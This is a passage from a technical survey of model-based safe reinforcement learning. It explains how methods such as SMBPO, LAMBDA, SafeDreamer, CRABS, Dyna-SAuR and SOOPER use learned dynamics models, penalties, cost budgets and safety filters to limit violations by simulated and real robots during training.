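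where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. A value of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A value of 1 corresponds to no finite difference, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips apart. Driving faster can therefore earn only a modest advantage over another safe clip, while leaving the road can cost much more.

With these safety answers, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it slowed down for bends and earned less reward than with the best version of plain preferences. The method tolerated mistakes about which safe clip was better, even when 60% of those answers were wrong. Mistakes about safety did far more damage, and performance broke down once more than about 15% of answers on pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong.

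Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe states during training, compared with about 50,000 steps on the grass for a model-free agent. The model-free agent had little reason to stay off the grass, since it earned 10 points for a new stretch of track and received a penalty of only 1 for driving onto the grass. Their count also excludes the 600 episodes of hand-played driving used to train the simulator, which included deliberate unsafe driving to stand in for records of past accidents. Rahtz and colleagues counted their contractors' falls as part of training, and by that standard Kazantzidis and colleagues' total would not be zero either.

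## Training a policy on trajectories predicted by a model

A dynamics model can also generate training data. It predicts what would happen if the agent followed its current policy, and a model-free learner trains on these predictions as though they were real experience. If the model predicts that the policy will walk a robot into a wall, the learner receives the penalty without any damage to the real robot. This method uses the model during training, so at each real step the agent only has to run its policy network, whereas a planner has to search for every action.

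Training on predicted trajectories can reduce violations in two ways. The agent needs fewer real steps, because the model can generate many predicted steps from each real one. Its real steps may also be safer, because the policy has already been trained on predictions of some of the dangers. Many results don't separate these effects. An agent that learns in a tenth of the steps has a tenth of the violations even if its violation rate per step is unchanged.

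### The training loop

Thomas and colleagues developed Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) for problems in which a catastrophe follows an irrecoverable state within $H^*$ steps. It adds a safety penalty to MBPO, a 2019 method by Janner et al. that trains a soft actor-critic agent on short predicted rollouts. SMBPO collects some initial data with a random policy and then repeats four steps:

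1. The agent plays an episode with its current policy and stores every transition.
2. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state and reward from all the data so far. The networks receive 2,000 training updates for every 250 real steps.
3. The program picks stored states at random and follows the current policy from each of them for ten steps inside the model. A randomly chosen network makes the prediction at each step.
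4. The critic, which estimates $Q$, and the policy train on batches that contain 10% real transitions and 90% predicted ones.

Starting the rollouts from stored states keeps them short. A ten-step rollout can begin 500 steps into an episode, so the model doesn't have to predict the earlier steps.

The designer supplies a function that determines whether a state is catastrophic. SMBPO applies this function to predicted states as well as real ones, so the agent can learn from a fall that was only predicted. A model-free agent could apply the function only to states it had reached.

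SMBPO doesn't check the policy's actions before the agent carries them out, so the agent's safety depends on its training. The initial random steps come before any training, so nothing prevents unsafe actions during them.

### How large the penalty must be

In SMBPO's training problem, an agent that enters a catastrophic state stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. The penalty $C$ must be large enough that no reward collected on the way to a catastrophe can outweigh it.

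Suppose that all ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An action that makes a catastrophe inevitable can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. Compared with an agent that earns $r_{\max}$ forever, it loses $r_{\max}+C$ at every step from $H^*$ onwards, which limits its discounted return to

$$\frac{r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}\,(r_{\max}+C)}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better whenever the first quantity is smaller than the second, and solving for $C$ gives

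$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10 and about 1.73 if $H^*$ is 100. These values can be this small because the agent receives the penalty $C$ at every step after the catastrophe. A penalty of 0.11 per step adds up to 11. Even after ten steps of discounting, this exceeds the 9.6 the agent could have earned before the catastrophe.

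As in Massiani and colleagues' analysis, the required penalty grows exponentially, here with $H^*$. For a slow process with an $H^*$ of 1,000, $C$ would have to exceed 23,000. The designer also doesn't know $H^*$ exactly, so has to choose a rollout length that probably exceeds it. SMBPO estimates the two reward limits from its data and recalculates $C$ after every episode.

### Worst-case predictions

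The derivation assumes that the agent knows the true transition function. To extend it to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated, so that the set of next states it predicts, $\hat T(s,a)$, always contains the true one. They then replace the usual update for $Q$ with a pessimistic one:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow \tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

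Here $\tilde r$ is the reward including the penalty. The update finds the value of the best action in each predicted next state and keeps the lowest of these values. Repeating the update leads to a single function $\underline{Q}$, which never exceeds the true value because the predicted states include the true next state.

The penalty keeps the true value of every unsafe action below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, so the worst-case values of unsafe actions are also below that threshold. If any action in a state has a worst-case value that reaches the threshold, the action with the highest worst-case value must be safe. The theorem gives no guarantee for states where no action's worst-case value reaches the threshold.

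The program that Thomas and colleagues tested averages over the networks' predictions instead of using this update. Averaging worked better in practice, probably because the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration.

Averaging the networks' predictions can lead the agent to choose an action that the worst-case update would reject. Suppose four of five networks predict that a risky action leads to a state worth 50, and the fifth predicts a catastrophe, which is worth −11 when $C$ is 0.11. The average is 37.8, so the agent prefers the risky action to a safe one that leads to a state worth 30. The formula for $C$ covers catastrophes that are certain to follow, but averaging gives this one a weight of only one in five. $C$ would have to exceed 0.5 for the agent to choose the safe action.

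The theorem also assumes that each action has exactly one outcome. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, in which an action is unsafe if the agent would face a risk of at least $p$ however well it acted afterwards. The sketch fails as written because its formula for $C$ has a negative divisor, $q\gamma^{H}-p$. Here $q$ is the minimum chance that a catastrophe follows an unsafe action within $H$ steps, and they note that it cannot exceed $p$. With rewards from 0 to 1, no positive penalty then satisfies the inequality behind the formula. This is expected because no finite penalty can make an agent prefer a risk just below $p$ to one just above it regardless of the rewards.

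### SMBPO in simulation

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to avoid falling over, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to keep its head off the ground. The robots earned reward for moving forward, and a violation ended the episode. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

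"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" compares SMBPO with MBPO, both with and without this bonus, and with four model-free methods: the model-free version of Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, and two methods that combine a safety critic with a penalty or a filter on actions.

Thomas and colleagues plot reward against cumulative violations, averaged over five runs, but don't tabulate the counts. They report that SMBPO performs similarly to or better than the model-free methods with a fraction of the violations. They tuned the model-free methods separately for each task but used the same rollout length and discount factor for SMBPO throughout, so tuning doesn't explain its advantage. However, SMBPO could check predicted states for danger, which the model-free methods could not. A single run took up to 72 hours on a graphics processor.

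The comparison with plain MBPO is more useful for identifying the cause, because MBPO has the same kind of model and learned from about as few samples. It had more violations because its objective did not penalize them. A model by itself mainly speeds up learning. In a further test, a larger $C$ led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

### Where prediction fails

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model as the input for the next, so errors accumulate. For example, the car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop. If its model overestimates the braking force by 5%, the predicted position is off by 5 centimetres after half a second of braking and 20 centimetres after one second, but the predicted stopping distance is 1.2 metres too short. If a pedestrian is 24 metres away, the model predicts that the car will stop just in time, but the real car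 hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second.

Braking is a mild case, because an error in one step does not enlarge the errors already made. When a robot is losing its balance, each step may enlarge the existing error. At 10% per step, the error grows 2.6-fold over ten steps and almost 14,000-fold over a hundred.

Training also leads the agent to exploit the model's mistakes. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning for autonomous driving, describes how a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. A policy trained on the model's predictions develops the same bias. Suppose 100 actions are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. If the model overestimates an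 action because it leaves out a hazard, training steers the agent toward that hazard.

If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe, real experience corrects the error, but the agent may crash in the process. An error can last longer when the model wrongly predicts that a safe corridor is dangerous, because the policy learns to avoid the corridor and collects no data that would reveal the mistake.

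### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for compounding error is to keep the rollouts short, as SMBPO does, but a short rollout may end before the catastrophe. The critic partly compensates for this, because once it assigns a low value to a state near the danger, rollouts that end in that state lower its estimates for earlier states. But the critic's estimates can also be wrong, and they are least reliable for states that appear in neither the agent's experience nor the model's rollouts.

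The problem is harder for methods that must keep total cost within a budget. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) points out that these methods need accurate estimates of a policy's cost, while the model's errors accumulate. On simulated walking robots, the paper's method matched the performance of model-free agents with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and kept to the cost limits about as well. If the cost per step were the same, the method would also commit 10 to 20 times fewer violations, entirely because it learns faster.

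An ensemble makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one network's mistake, especially if a different network makes the prediction at each step. It requires more computation, however, and does not help against mistakes that all its networks share.

An uncertainty penalty goes further and makes unfamiliar territory unattractive. The learner trains on

$$\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, for example by how much the networks disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the agent where the model is reliable, but as Qu and colleagues observe, the agent then gives up any improvement that lies beyond its data. The penalty also depends on a good measure of uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of research available up to September 2026, cite settings in which unreliable uncertainty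 estimates impaired learning. They add that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans an agent selects, because the agent selects those with the most attractive predictions.

Qu and colleagues broaden the training data by using weak drivers and scripted disturbances to cause accidents in a simulator. An expert policy labels every state with the action the driver should have taken. The model then learns the consequences of mistakes before its own planner starts driving. This requires a simulator realistic enough for the accidents to resemble real ones.

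### A cost budget inside the model

Many studies replace SMBPO's penalty with a cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier. The model must then predict cost as well as reward, and any error in the predicted cost carries over to the multiplier.

*Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) combines PPO and a Lagrange multiplier with an ensemble of eight networks. The policy trains on predicted rollouts of 80 steps, while real episodes last 750. A rollout therefore accumulates much less cost than an episode, and comparing that cost with the budget for a full episode would make an unsafe policy appear safe.

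Jayant and Bhatnagar found that shrinking the budget in proportion to rollout length, from 18 violations per 750-step episode to about 1.9 per 80-step rollout, still led to too many violations, because the predicted costs were inaccurate. They therefore multiply the episode budget by a factor $\beta$, which they set to 0.02. This gives a budget of 0.36 per rollout, or about one violation in every 220 steps instead of one in 42. The factor has no theoretical basis and has to be found by trial. If it is too small, the agent earns little reward.

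Jayant and Bhatnagar also limit how long the policy can exploit the model's errors. After each round of training on predictions, they use each of the six best networks to check whether the policy has improved. If it has improved under fewer than about two thirds of them, the agent stops training on predictions and collects new real data.

They tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal among 15 hazards. Within 450,000 real steps, the agent earned as much reward as model-free PPO with a Lagrange multiplier did in about two million, and its final policy stayed within the budget. It also accumulated about 60% fewer violations before converging.

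These figures suggest that the model-based agent's real steps were no safer than the model-free agent's. Jayant and Bhatnagar report that the model-based agent needed three to four times fewer real steps, but its violations fell only by a factor of 2.5. It therefore had 20 to 60% more violations per step. Part of this difference may arise because agents have most of their violations early in training, so a longer run lowers the average per step. In either case, the model-based agent had fewer violations in total because its training was shorter.

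The model-based agent took almost six hours to run its 450,000 steps, while the model-free agent converged in 14 minutes, partly because it collected data on eight processors at once. The model-free agent is therefore more practical in a simulator. On a real robot, where each violation might damage something, reducing violations is worth six hours of computing.

The method failed on a four-legged robot with 12 controls. The model-based agent ended with a reward of −0.69, compared with 1.63 for the model-free agent with a multiplier and 21.3 for unconstrained PPO. Jayant and Bhatnagar attribute this partly to the safety constraint, because a cautious agent explores less and so its model learns from less varied data. In the simpler task, the model's prediction error fell more slowly when the agent had to obey the constraint.

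### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) treats uncertainty about reward and uncertainty about danger differently. Its agent, LAMBDA, receives only 64-by-64-pixel camera images. LAMBDA's world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers will change.

LAMBDA draws five plausible versions of the world model and uses each to predict 15-step rollouts. Critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the last step. The agent then trains on the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, as an approximation to

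$$\max_\pi\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le d$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of plausible models. Suppose the five cost estimates are 12, 15, 18, 20 and 31, and the budget is 25. The average of 19.2 is within the budget, but LAMBDA uses 31 and makes the policy more cautious. The highest reward estimate may come from a different version of the model.

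This avoids the problem that led Thomas and colleagues to average instead of using the worst case. Their worst case applied to reward and danger together, so it also discouraged the agent from exploring places that were merely unfamiliar. LAMBDA encourages the agent to explore such places as long as none of its five models predicts high costs there. If the reward turns out to be lower than predicted, the agent has wasted a few steps.

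A version of LAMBDA that averaged over the five models was less safe and earned less reward. This version dropped both the optimism and the pessimism, so the test does not show which mattered more. In another test, As and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the trained policy with Liu and colleagues' planner, and the agent did considerably worse. When the goal was out of view, the trained policy usually turned the robot until it could see the goal. The planner had no critic to estimate the later reward from looking around.

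The main comparison covers six Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25 cost units per 1,000-step episode. As and colleagues report the cost of the final policy and the cost per step over the whole of training. Multiplied by 1,000, the second figure shows how an average training episode compared with the budget:

| Task | Final cost per episode | Average cost per episode in training |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, level 1 | 11.2 | 34 |
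| Point robot, goal, level 2 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car robot, goal | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point robot, push a box | 21.4 | 17 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, goal | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA's final policy was within the budget on all six tasks, which none of the model-free methods achieved. During training, however, LAMBDA exceeded the budget on average in every task except the box task, which it never learned.

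LAMBDA's cost rate during training was also slightly worse than that of the model-free Lagrangian methods. On a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, LAMBDA averaged 0.47 and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 0.41. But LAMBDA trained for only one or two million steps, while the model-free agents trained for ten million, or 100 million for the four-legged robot. Multiplying each rate by the length of the run gives a total cost for Lagrangian PPO that is 4 to 46 times LAMBDA's, depending on the task. On the first task, the totals would be about 295,000 for Lagrangian PPO and 34,000 for LAMBDA.

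These totals overstate the difference if the model-free agents could have stopped sooner. The choice of measure still matters, because LAMBDA does worse on cost per step but far better on total cost. Yarden As and colleagues name safety during learning, and not only at the end, as an open problem. They suggest that an agent that knew from the start which states are costly might learn to avoid them from predicted experience alone. SMBPO assumes the agent has this knowledge.

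### Planning and policy training in one agent

A world model can also support planning and policy training in the same agent. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost predictor and a cost critic to Dreamer, an agent that learns its behaviour inside a world model. One version trains a policy on 15-step predicted rollouts with a Lagrange multiplier. In two others, a cross-entropy planner chooses the actions taken in the real environment, and a policy trained only for reward suggests some of the candidates.

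Like Jayant and Bhatnagar's agent, the planner has to compare the cost of a short prediction with a budget for a whole episode. Jayant and Bhatnagar scale down the budget, but Huang and colleagues scale up the predicted cost, so a cost of 0.3 over 15 steps becomes 20 over a 1,000-step episode. The planner considers only trajectories whose scaled cost is within the budget. If there are too few, it favours the trajectories with the lowest cost.

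Scaling up the predicted cost of the next few steps assumes that the rest of the episode will be like them. A robot on open ground with a hazard just beyond the prediction horizon would look safe. One version therefore ranks the trajectories that pass the check by their predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost critic's long-term estimate. The scaled cost doesn't depend on the critic, and the critic's estimate includes costs beyond the horizon, so each can help correct some of the other's errors.

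Huang and colleagues report nearly zero-cost performance on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with both camera images and low-dimensional inputs. The agent may still have committed many violations before reaching that low cost per episode. Because planning at every step takes time, they offer the version with a trained policy for robots that must react quickly.

### Robots that follow instructions

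*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot arm must handle objects without touching nearby obstacles. The world model is a video generator adapted to predict what the camera would show after each group of eight movements.

For each instruction, the policy proposes 16 trajectories and the world model predicts the frames for each. One network predicts from these frames whether the task has succeeded, and another estimates the probability of contact at every step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief danger still raises the cost of a long, otherwise safe trajectory. The policy then trains with GRPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

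The benchmark places obstacles close to the target object in Level I and along the arm's path in Level II. All the methods trained on Level I only. The comparison includes SafeVLA, which has a safety constraint but no world model, and WMPO, which has a world model but no safety constraint. All of them started from the same network, trained on collision-free demonstrations. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without a collision:

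| Method | World model | Safety constraint | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | no | no | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | no | yes | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | yes | no | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| *SafeDojo* | yes | yes | 53.3% | 49.6% |

On Level I, the world model and the constraint each added about six percentage points, and together they added 14. On Level II, where the obstacles were in unfamiliar places, using the world model with the constraint was barely better than using the constraint alone. This is consistent with the concern that a learned model helps most near its training data.

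Even the best agent failed or collided in almost half of all episodes. On Level I it completed its task 64.5% of the time, so about one success in six involved a collision. Yet inside the world model, the chosen policy's average cost was 0.10, half the budget of 0.2. The developers acknowledge that meeting this budget does not show that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

The model learned about danger from collisions in a conventional simulator. For each group of four tasks, the developers used 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of which included a collision. A model-free agent could also have collided in that simulator without doing harm, so the benchmark shows a better final policy rather than fewer harmful mistakes. The test on real robots is closer to the original purpose because adapting the system required only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. Across five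 real tasks, the system succeeded without a collision in 70% of trials, a higher rate than any other method tested, though there were few trials.

The study also tested how useful predicted frames are for judging danger. The standard contact network receives the world model's current state and the proposed movements, but not the frames predicted to follow. On one task, it achieved 48% safe success, compared with 36% for a version that used only predicted frames. Adding the predicted frames to the standard inputs raised safe success to 50% but lowered overall task success from 60% to 58%. The developers suspect that accumulated prediction errors made the added input noisy.

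### Finding the cause of a failure

When an agent trained on predictions has an accident, the dynamics model is only one possible cause. Wang and colleagues trace such failures through six stages: the data, the agent's internal state, prediction, evaluation, action and later updates. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. If a planner chooses a disastrous manoeuvre because the training data contained no examples of it, they attribute the failure to the data, even though the error first appears in a prediction.

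World models that work on images can miss a hazard for a reason that does not apply to SMBPO's models. They compress the camera images, and may keep the details that predict reward while discarding one that predicts danger. All their later predictions can then omit the hazard, even if they are otherwise accurate.

An agent that satisfies its predicted cost limit may still cause accidents because it has underestimated the true cost. Even if its predictions are perfect, accidents can happen when the budget is wrong or the cost function omits a hazard. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that constrained model-based policies still violate their constraints while they learn and explore.

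Updating the model on new data is a further risk, because the model can forget dangers it learned earlier. Wang and colleagues review studies of this problem, which measure whether agents still perform earlier tasks but not whether they do so safely.

Finding the cause of a failure takes an experiment. As and colleagues suspected that LAMBDA failed at the box task because the box hid the goal from the agent's camera. When they made the box partly transparent and changed nothing else, the agent learned to push it to the goal safely. Few of the studies that Wang and colleagues examined measure both how confident a model is about hazardous actions and how risky the plans chosen from its predictions are. Without both measurements, a low number of violations could mean either that the model predicts danger well or only that the agent rarely came near danger.

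## Using a model to veto dangerous actions

A learned model can also check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The model predicts where a proposed action could lead, and if the agent might not be able to stay safe afterwards, a safer action replaces it. Engineers call a component that does this a safety filter. The blockers and safety critics described earlier do a similar job, but blockers learn from a person's decisions and critics learn from recorded failures. A filter with a dynamics model can reject an action that has never gone wrong in the data.

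The agent starts in a small region where it knows how to stay safe. The data it collects there improve its model, which lets it expand the region. The car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop, but its model puts the distance anywhere between 20 and 35, so the agent brakes when a pedestrian is 35 metres away. Each time it brakes, it records how quickly the car slows down, and after some practice the model's range might narrow to between 24 and 27 metres. The agent can now wait until the pedestrian is 27 metres away before braking. It has learned this without entering any situation that it could not show to be safe using its old model.

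### A region the agent cannot leave

Luo and Ma define the region with a barrier certificate, a function $h$ that gives every state a number. The certified region consists of all states with $h(s)\ge 0$. For a policy $\pi$ and a model that predicts a set of possible next states $\hat T(s,a)$, the certificate must meet three conditions:

- The starting state $s_0$ is in the region: $h(s_0)\ge 0$.
- No catastrophic state is in the region: $h(s)<0$ for all of them.
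- The policy never leads out of the region: if $h(s)\ge 0$, then $h(s')\ge 0$ for every $s'$ in $\hat T(s,\pi(s))$.

Together they keep the agent safe forever, by induction. The agent starts inside the region, and whenever it is inside, all the predicted next states are too. If the model is calibrated, the true next state is one of them, so the agent never leaves the region. The region contains no catastrophic states. It also contains no irrecoverable states, because an agent in an irrecoverable state would eventually reach a catastrophic one.

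For the car, a certificate can be written by hand. Let $x$ be the distance to the pedestrian in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second, and let the policy be full braking. If the longest plausible stopping distance from 20 metres per second is 35 metres, then

$$h(x,v)=x-35\left(\frac{v}{20}\right)^2$$

is the gap minus the longest plausible stopping distance. A moving car that has reached the pedestrian has $x=0$, so $h$ is negative. During braking, each metre travelled shortens the gap by one metre and the stopping distance by at least one metre, so $h$ never falls. At 20 metres per second, $h$ is 5 when the pedestrian is 40 metres away and −5 at 30 metres. The real car could still stop from 30 metres, but the model cannot yet rule out a collision.

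Few systems are simple enough for this, so Luo and Ma's method, CRABS, trains a neural network $f$ and sets

$$h(s)=1-\log\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big)-B(s)$$

The designer supplies $B$, which is close to 0 in allowed states and above 1 in catastrophic ones. At the start, $h$ is about $1-\log 2$, or 0.31, and in a catastrophic state it is below $1-B(s)$, which is negative. The first two conditions therefore hold whatever the network has learned. (In the experiments, $B$ reaches 1 only when the agent is 1% past the safety limit, so there is a thin strip where this argument fails.)

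Meeting the third condition takes training. The program keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards places where the policy seems most likely to leave the region. It then adjusts $f$ to remove the violations it finds. This search can miss a violation, and a single missed violation is enough to break the induction.

A certified policy alone would collect little new data, because it always takes the same action in the same state. CRABS therefore draws 100 actions from a noisy version of the policy and executes one whose predicted next states all lie in the region. If none qualifies, the agent takes the certified policy's action, which Luo and Ma call the safeguard. By the third condition, this action keeps the agent in the region. In the car example, the agent could accelerate freely on a clear road and could always brake near the edge of the region.

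The CRABS agents had no violations in four runs on each of four small tasks, including the inverted pendulum, on which earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs. SAC earned more reward than CRABS on two of the tasks but had many violations. The safeguard is of little use without a good certificate: when Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-designed one, the agent had many violations and earned little reward.

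Sixteen runs without a violation are a good result, but too few to show that violations are very rare. If each run had a one-in-six chance of a violation, all sixteen would still be clean about 5% of the time. The method is also slow, taking about 12 hours per run on three of the tasks and 60 hours on the fourth, including 33 hours to train the certificate. Luo and Ma used only small tasks because they could not learn sufficiently accurate and calibrated models for larger ones.

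### Treating uncertainty as a failure

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) applied a safety filter to a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six controls. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains the filter by reinforcement learning inside the dynamics model, where failures do no harm, but the method has no certificate.

A filter trained this way could come to rely on the model's mistakes. Eisele and colleagues therefore estimate the epistemic uncertainty in each prediction, and call a state and action "certain" if that uncertainty is below a threshold. During the filter's training, an imagined rollout ends in failure if the agent enters a catastrophic state or leaves the set of certain states and actions, so the filter learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as falls.

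The filter earns 1 for every step without a failure and $-1/(1-\gamma)$ for a failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 100. If a failure comes after $T$ steps, the return is

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

A filter that maximises this return delays failure as long as possible. The return is about 0 if the agent fails after 69 steps, about 73 if it fails after 200, and 100 if it never fails.

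To restrict the learner's choice, the filter draws a hyperplane, a flat boundary, through the space of actions and permits only the actions on one side. The agent executes the permitted action closest to the one proposed:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a-a^{\text{proposed}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top a\ge b$$

In each state, the filter outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1. The direction of $u$ determines which side is permitted, and its length determines how much the filter forbids:

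$$w=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert},\qquad b=\big(2\lVert u\rVert-1\big)\sum_i|w_i|$$

Suppose a car has two controls, steering and throttle, both between −1 and 1, with negative throttle meaning braking. If the filter outputs $u=(0,-0.75)$, then $w=(0,-1)$ and $b=0.5$, so the throttle must be at most −0.5. The filter would then change a proposed action with steering 0.2 and throttle 0.8 to one with steering 0.2 and throttle −0.5. If $u$ had the same direction but a length of 0.05, the filter would forbid only throttle above 0.9. Training includes a small penalty on the length of $u$ to discourage unnecessary intervention.

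An earlier method, DH-RL, outputs $w$ and $b$ directly, so infinitely many outputs describe the same boundary, and many outputs give boundaries that don't pass through the available actions at all. When Eisele and colleagues used this form in their system, it did not learn a reliable filter that also allowed high returns. A single flat boundary also cannot express "swerve left or right, but don't go straight on". It suits systems in which the effect of an action is proportional to its size.

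In each cycle, Dyna-SAuR trains the model on all the data so far, trains a filter in the model, and then trains a control policy that acts through the filter for 40,000 real steps. The policy loses reward in proportion to how far the filter changes its actions, so it learns to propose safe ones.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on the walker and on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. They placed the cart's goal near the end of the track, so the agent had to drive fast towards a boundary it must not cross. The walker had to keep its height and torso angle within limits. Once it has jumped, nothing can stop it from rising too high, so the filter must intervene before take-off.

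The agents compared with Dyna-SAuR included PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, DH-RL, and Infoprop-Dyna, which is model-based but has no safety mechanism. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures as each of them, and on CartPole it failed at most once per run. Infoprop-Dyna is the most informative comparison of the three because it had the same starting data and a similar model. It still failed many times, which suggests that the filter, rather than faster learning, made Dyna-SAuR safe.

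The filter also reduced the agent's reward. Dyna-SAuR earned less than Infoprop-Dyna on both tasks. On CartPole it still did better than the other safe methods, and on the walker it did about as well as PPO with a multiplier.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Designers often have a safe but slow policy, for example from a simulator or recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a policy as a fallback in SOOPER, their method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The learner chooses the actions until continuing might exceed a cost budget $d$, and then the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

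At step $t$, the agent executes the learner's action only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c(s_\tau,a_\tau)}_{\text{cost so far}}\;+\;\gamma^{t}\,\overline{Q}_c(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d$$

Here $\overline{Q}_c(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the fallback policy afterwards. To compute it, SOOPER follows the model's average prediction and adds an extra cost at every step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty, because finding the worst case among all plausible models would take too much computation. Wendl and colleagues prove that if the extra cost is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the worst case.

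Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has incurred a cost of 2. The model predicts a further cost of 1.5 if the agent takes a shortcut and then follows the fallback policy, and the uncertainty adds 2. The total of 5.5 exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy takes over. Once the agent has gathered more data near the shortcut, the uncertainty might add only 0.3. The total is then 3.8, and the agent is allowed to take the shortcut.

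The learner trains on imagined rollouts, which end whenever the rule would switch to the fallback policy. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would collect from that point. If this is less than the learner could collect by continuing safely, it learns to avoid triggering the switch. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the problem without a Lagrange multiplier. In two tasks, agents trained without these early endings continued to incur high costs.

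The paper's safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

- The model is calibrated for all states, actions and episodes.
- Random disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread at every step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designer knows limits on how fast they change and how complex the dynamics are.
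- The fallback policy keeps within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. Its expected cost from any state must also be no higher than that of a comparison policy, apparently the best permitted one.

The guarantee concerns expected cost, so it doesn't rule out catastrophes. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

The proof also has a gap when outcomes are random, because the rule counts the costs already incurred but not the risks already taken. Suppose the budget is 5, each overtaking manoeuvre has a 4% chance of a crash that costs 100, and the fallback policy never overtakes and costs nothing. Even with a perfect model, the expected cost of one manoeuvre is 4, so the rule allows it. If there is no crash, the cost so far is still zero, so the rule allows another. An agent that tries to overtake 25 times has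 a 64% chance of crashing. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 64, almost 13 times the budget.

The proof averages the cost of switching to the fallback policy over all the states that might follow an action. But the agent switches only in the bad states, and in the good ones it takes a new risk. The proof works if every action has only one possible outcome. With random outcomes, whenever the agent takes a risk, the rule would also have to deduct that risk's expected cost from the budget.

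This problem did not show up in the experiments. Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length, then let the agent learn in the correct version. On all five tasks, which included a walking humanoid, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. It also earned at least as much reward as any other method that kept to the budget. These averages come from batches of 128 episodes, so they measure expected cost, not whether individual episodes were safe.

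They also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing its actions 60 times a second. When the car hit a tyre, its kinetic energy at that moment counted against its budget, so a gentle touch counted little. Over five runs, the car stayed within its budget throughout training and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. The experiment shows that the method can limit damage on real hardware, which is a weaker requirement than never touching a tyre.

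A better fallback policy can also speed up learning. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared two fallback policies, one that had learned an easier version of the task and one that only braked. Both kept the agent within its budget, but the agent with the braking policy learned more slowly.

### Exploring to enlarge the region

If the agent seeks only reward, its safe region may stop growing before it includes the best policy. Suppose a warehouse robot can earn a large reward at the top of a ramp, but the ramp is forbidden because the model's predictions there are too uncertain. The robot could safely learn how its wheels grip on a slope by driving near the foot of the ramp. But doing so earns no reward, so the robot stays on the flat floor and the ramp remains forbidden.

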